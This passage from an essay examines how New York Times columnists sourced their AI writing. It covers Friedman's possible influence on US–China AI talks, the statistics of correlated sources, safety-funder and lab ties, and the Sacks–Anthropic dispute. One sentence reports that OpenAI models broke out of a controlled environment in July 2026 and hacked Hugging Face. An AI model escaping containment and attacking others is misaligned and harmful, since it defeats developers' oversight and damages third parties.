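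Officials also had their own reasons to worry. As Singer noted in May, Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial sector to prepare. He was also the official who worked on the incident channel, in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. La Nación ran Friedman's column only after those meetings.

No American or Chinese official appears to have credited Friedman or Mundie with the dialogue, the channel or the November statements.

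### Why the order of events proves little

Governments announce summit dates well in advance and editors want columns that fit the news, so a column calling for cooperation will appear before almost any meeting between Trump and Xi, whether or not anyone in government reads it. Friedman also wrote about AI and China so often that any agreement after September 2025 would have come fairly soon after one of his columns.

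The more likely an agreement was without Friedman, the weaker the evidence it provides of his influence. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he influenced the officials who planned the summits. They put the chance of a dialogue on AI at 90% if he did and 70% if he didn't, given Mythos and the number of other people who wanted talks. Once the dialogue is announced, their estimate of the chance that he had influence should rise only to 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7), or about 6%.

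An agreement between the governments to build a trust adjudicator would have been much stronger evidence of Friedman's influence, because it would be hard to explain where they got the idea except from Mundie. If the chance of that result were 10% with Friedman's influence and 0.5% without it, the same calculation would give a 51% probability that he had influence. These figures are invented, but other reasonable guesses would lead to a similar gap.

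The case for a more modest kind of influence is stronger. Two weeks before the Washington summit, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that people generally assumed cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI was impossible. Friedman had been arguing against that assumption in the *New York Times* for a year. He may have made it a little easier for officials to propose talks without looking naive, although Democrats, who trust the *Times* most, weren't the ones negotiating.

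Even the agreement that sounds most like Friedman's shared moral principles originated before his column on the trust adjudicator. In November 2024, ten months before the column, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen talks extended that principle to other military decisions.

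## The risks of narrow sourcing

Friedman worked out his plan for China with a single friend. Klein's sourcing seems much safer, because he wrote about AGI after a couple of months of calls from many people. But his callers moved in overlapping circles, and a dozen such people can give a columnist little more than one opinion.

### Who the columnists relied on

| Source | Columnist | Job at the time | Known ties to a lab or safety funder | What the columnist told readers about them |
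|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Klein, 2023 | Head of a safety nonprofit | Had worked at OpenAI | That he had left OpenAI |
| Alondra Nelson | Klein, 2023 | Former White House science official | None known | – |
| Ben Buchanan | Klein, 2025 | Professor at Johns Hopkins | Had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded; later advised Anthropic | That no lab was paying him; unclear on CSET |
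| Daniel Kokotajlo | Douthat, 2025 | Lead author of *AI 2027* | Had worked at OpenAI; a teammate's firm had a stake in Anthropic | Unclear on the stake |
| Dean Ball | Klein, 2026 | Think-tank fellow, former Trump adviser | None known | – |
| Alex Bores | Klein, 2026 | New York legislator and candidate | Donors from the AI safety community | Unclear |
| Craig Mundie | Friedman, 2025–26 | Former Microsoft executive | Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI after he left | His Microsoft past and their friendship |
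| Anthropic | Friedman, 2026 | Developer of Mythos | Is a frontier lab | That the claims were Anthropic's |
| Unnamed technologists | Friedman, 2026 | Unknown | Probably worked for companies in the talks | Only that they were "involved" |

"None known" can change, since a source may join a lab after the interview, as Buchanan did.

The seven named people did not all hold the same views. Nelson told senators not to pause AI, and Ball thought many people in the safety community were naive about policy. The sourcing was narrowest on when AGI would arrive, where Klein and Douthat relied mainly on people who had worked in the labs, followed their research or dealt with them in government.

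People with different employers may also have learned from the same places. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four ways the AI safety community spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, members of the community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees them a continuing say in debates about AI. A columnist who calls sources at a company, a university and a think tank may therefore be talking to three people who read the same forum.

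Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. They escaped some of academia's bad habits but may also have lost some of its strengths.

### Why agreement among connected sources is weak evidence

Asking several people for an estimate helps because their errors partly cancel. One person guesses too early, another too late, and the average is closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Averaging doesn't help if everyone errs in the same direction.

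Statisticians measure this with the correlation between people's errors, r. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose n people estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Each estimate has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely it tends to miss. The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent sources:

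**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)**

For 12 sources with r = 0.6, this is 12 ÷ 7.6, or about 1.6. The value of r is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it for the people who talk to columnists about AI. The result changes quickly even at low correlations:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number of sources, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 |

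If each person's forecast typically misses by four years, the average of 12 independent forecasts would miss by about 1.2 years. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would miss by about 3.2 years, which is only slightly better than asking one person.

Calling more people from the same circle hardly helps. With r = 0.6, a hundred connected sources are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no larger number would do better. Adding one unconnected person to the original 12, and giving that person's estimate its proper weight, raises the effective number from 1.6 to 2.6. So if Klein had already spoken to 12 people from the same circle, a thirteenth call to an equally well-informed outsider would have added more than calling everyone else in the circle.

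The formula is about shared errors, and people can agree without sharing any. If 12 engineers each watch a model break into a network, they will agree because they all saw it happen. Forecasts are more vulnerable to shared errors because people base them on assumptions, such as how far the scaling laws will hold, and pass those assumptions on to one another. A columnist can therefore learn a lot by asking each source how they arrived at a forecast date. If five of them cite the same paper or the same friend, that suggests a higher r.

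### Fellows, former officials and company staff

Officials often hear from the safety community through their own staff. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and Georgetown paid Buchanan under the same law while he was in the White House.

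Horizon's fellows worked close to the Senate's decisions on AI. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who helped Chuck Schumer lead on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND think tank more than $15 million in April and May 2023 to study AI and biosecurity. That April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the draft wasn't final, and that its funders can't influence its conclusions. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and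 others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". No senator is known to have credited a column on AI with a similar effect that year.

Several of these people also had links to Anthropic. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined a five-member trust that Anthropic had set up. An Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario.

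Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy did say in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they needn't hold any particular worldview. Supporters and critics attributed the network's growth to a shortage of technical staff in Washington. Without the fellows, some offices would probably have relied more on company lobbyists. Klein had been urging safety researchers that summer to get to know congressional staff, so the network was doing much of what he recommended.

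In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

Anthropic meanwhile hired people who had worked in government. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, appeared before the Senate again in December 2025 as Anthropic's head of national security and submitted *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's in-house think tank from 2015 to 2025, joined the company in 2026 to study how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026).

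The hires from Biden's staff annoyed the Trump administration. Officials complained about them at a White House meeting in the spring of 2025, according to Albergotti. That June Anthropic nearly hired a Republican as its top government relations official, then called it off and promoted a former Obama official, The Information reported. It later added a senior figure from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*.

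An official could therefore hear the same warning from a fellow in the office, a company's briefing and a columnist's podcast, and treat it as three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose she begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and that she is three times as likely to hear each warning if AGI is that close as if it is not. If the three warnings are independent, her estimate should rise to 87%. If all three come from the same forecast, it should rise only to 43%. No official is known to have heard all three, but the routes existed, and few people would think to ask whether the warnings had a common origin.

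By 2024, IBM and Meta were also leading a campaign to persuade Congress that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated and that strict rules would help China. Klein had criticized safety researchers for not knowing Congressman Ted Lieu, who had once said that frontier AI freaked him out. Lieu now wanted to know exactly what the threat was before he would legislate.

### David Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

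On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks was answering a post in which Anthropic's Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

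Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, only because Congress had failed to act.

A week later Dario Amodei gave the company's formal answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He argued that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the company had hired people from both parties and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council.

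The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, because a company too small for the law has nothing to comply with. But a law that covers only large developers could still give some of them an advantage by costing others more, and Anthropic had helped to shape this one.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on All In, a podcast he co-hosts, where the investor Gavin Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said the public distrusted AI mainly because the industry hadn't delivered on its promises, not because people like him had warned of the risks. Sacks then warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. In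 *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must follow food safety rules.

Critics on the left had made much the same charge two years earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with Nelson and others, told Politico that effective altruists' focus on catastrophe bordered on "fearmongering". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied, as Amodei later would, that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. But Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted the government to deal with bias and privacy in existing systems, while Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible.

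Neither version of the charge shows that the warnings were false. A company can profit from a real danger, and Sacks himself took Anthropic's warning about Mythos and hacking fairly seriously. He had interests of his own, since venture capitalists invest in startups. A source's financial interest gives a columnist good reason to check the claim with someone who doesn't share that interest.

### Who gets quoted about AI

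News coverage of AI relies heavily on the companies that make it. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The Times tended to call industry insiders "experts", but one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat didn't report how many articles she analysed. She also didn't separate columns from news, so her figures describe the newspaper as a whole rather than the columns Klein, Douthat and Friedman wrote for it.

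Studies from other countries found something similar before ChatGPT's release. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles on AI in eight months of British coverage were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a German study of public opinion, cites two analyses in which only 4% of articles in British and German media cited anyone from civil society.

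A few journalists also write much of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them, about one in fifteen. If these journalists use the same contacts, people who read several newspapers won't get many more points of view than people who read one.

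Opinion articles may have different problems. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 Swedish articles on AI, of which academics wrote 31, more than any other group. Politicians and people from nonprofits never raised long-term risk. Academics wrote many of the articles that did, but these came from only a few people, including a mathematician who wrote four. Readers might have taken those four articles as a sign that mathematicians in general were worried.

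Klein's sourcing in early 2023 was fairly broad by the standards of this research. He quoted Margaret Mitchell and Gary Marcus, both critics of the industry, and interviewed Nelson about people's rights when a computer makes decisions about them. The later cases mostly left out people who work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. They also included little from workers whose jobs were at risk, or from developers of open models, whom some of the proposed rules would affect most. Friedman's Mythos column included no independent security researcher.

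Columnists are unlikely to find these people through their existing contacts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped the links between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mainly study fairness and present harms. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the study removed the 100 best-connected authors, those paths disappeared. If a columnist asks a safety researcher for more names, the researcher will therefore probably suggest other safety researchers.

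### What the insiders got right

Insiders do have one great advantage, because they see new models first. Anthropic was warning officials about Mythos before the public could have tested it, and British government testers later confirmed much of what the company had said about hacking. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a controlled environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, according to Kahn, OpenAI disclosed that a different, unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules, and nobody outside OpenAI could have told a columnist about Astra before then.

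Progress through 2026 confirmed much of what Klein's callers had said about capabilities. A columnist who had balanced each caller with a sceptic in 2025 might have left readers less prepared for that progress. Some officials had to reverse themselves. Sacks used to mock a "doomer industrial complex", but after Mythos, Platformer remarked that it included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials.

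If the assumption that connected sources share is sound, they will all be right, as they mostly were about the speed of progress. This is consistent with the formula, which shows only that their agreement adds little to what one of them could have told the columnist.

Their record was still uneven. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI back several times. In mid-2025, according to The Daily Beast, Sacks complained that a three-year-old prediction by Amodei about AI and biological weapons had not come true. Amodei conceded in 2026 that the industry hadn't yet delivered its promised benefits.

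Knowing what a model can do is also different from knowing what the government should do about it. An engineer who has watched a model break into a network knows something that senators don't, but has no such advantage in judging whether licensing would protect the public or only the largest companies. Even the labs disagreed about that in 2023, when Altman supported licences and Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

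In the six cases, many people who agreed about the technology still disagreed about policy, as Ball and Bores did. Buchanan wanted to use the time before AGI to stay ahead of China, while Friedman wanted the United States and China to build a common system of trust.

Being right about capabilities didn't make the insiders right about policy. Readers could easily miss this, because the same guest usually discussed both in one interview. Klein separated the two when he interviewed Buchanan, accepting his forecast but criticising his lack of a plan. Columnists could go further by inviting a lab researcher to explain what the models can do and someone with experience of regulating an industry to discuss the law.

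### What columnists say about their sources

Klein has been open about his friendships with people who work on AI, and before the Buchanan interview he told listeners what kinds of people had been calling him. He didn't name them, so listeners couldn't check how many had worked together. During the Pentagon dispute he said he had talked to people on both sides, and talking to both sides is a better safeguard than counting sources.

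In a March 2025 column, Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, argued that people should take AGI seriously partly because those closest to the technology were among the most worried. This inference is reasonable if they are worried because of what they have seen. It is weaker if people who were already worried about AI were the most likely to join a lab, as many of Anthropic's founders and early staff did. According to CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, Roose has since written *The AGI Chronicles*, whose subtitle describes it as "the inside story" of the race to build such systems.

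Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer and hosted the Times podcast Hard Fork with Roose, has a closer tie to a lab and discloses it in unusual detail. His partner became a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and they got engaged in February 2026. Platformer's *Ethics policy* says that his fiancé got the job without Anthropic knowing about the relationship, doesn't share confidential information with him and isn't a source. They share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate.

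Newton emails a link to this disclosure to every new subscriber and includes one on the home page and in every edition. He also links to it at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column doesn't mention Anthropic. In the opening lines of his column on the Trump administration's response to Mythos, for example, he told readers that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Readers can decide how much to discount what he writes without having to remember the relationship or look it up.

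The disclosure covers Newton's own tie, but most of the ties in the six cases belonged to sources. Columnists could also list each guest's employers and main funders in the episode notes, and update the notes if a guest later joins a lab. The notes for Buchanan's episode would have listed CSET in March 2025 and added Anthropic at the end of May. Even with a complete list, listeners would learn only that two guests might share an assumption, and the columnist would still have to find someone who didn't share it.
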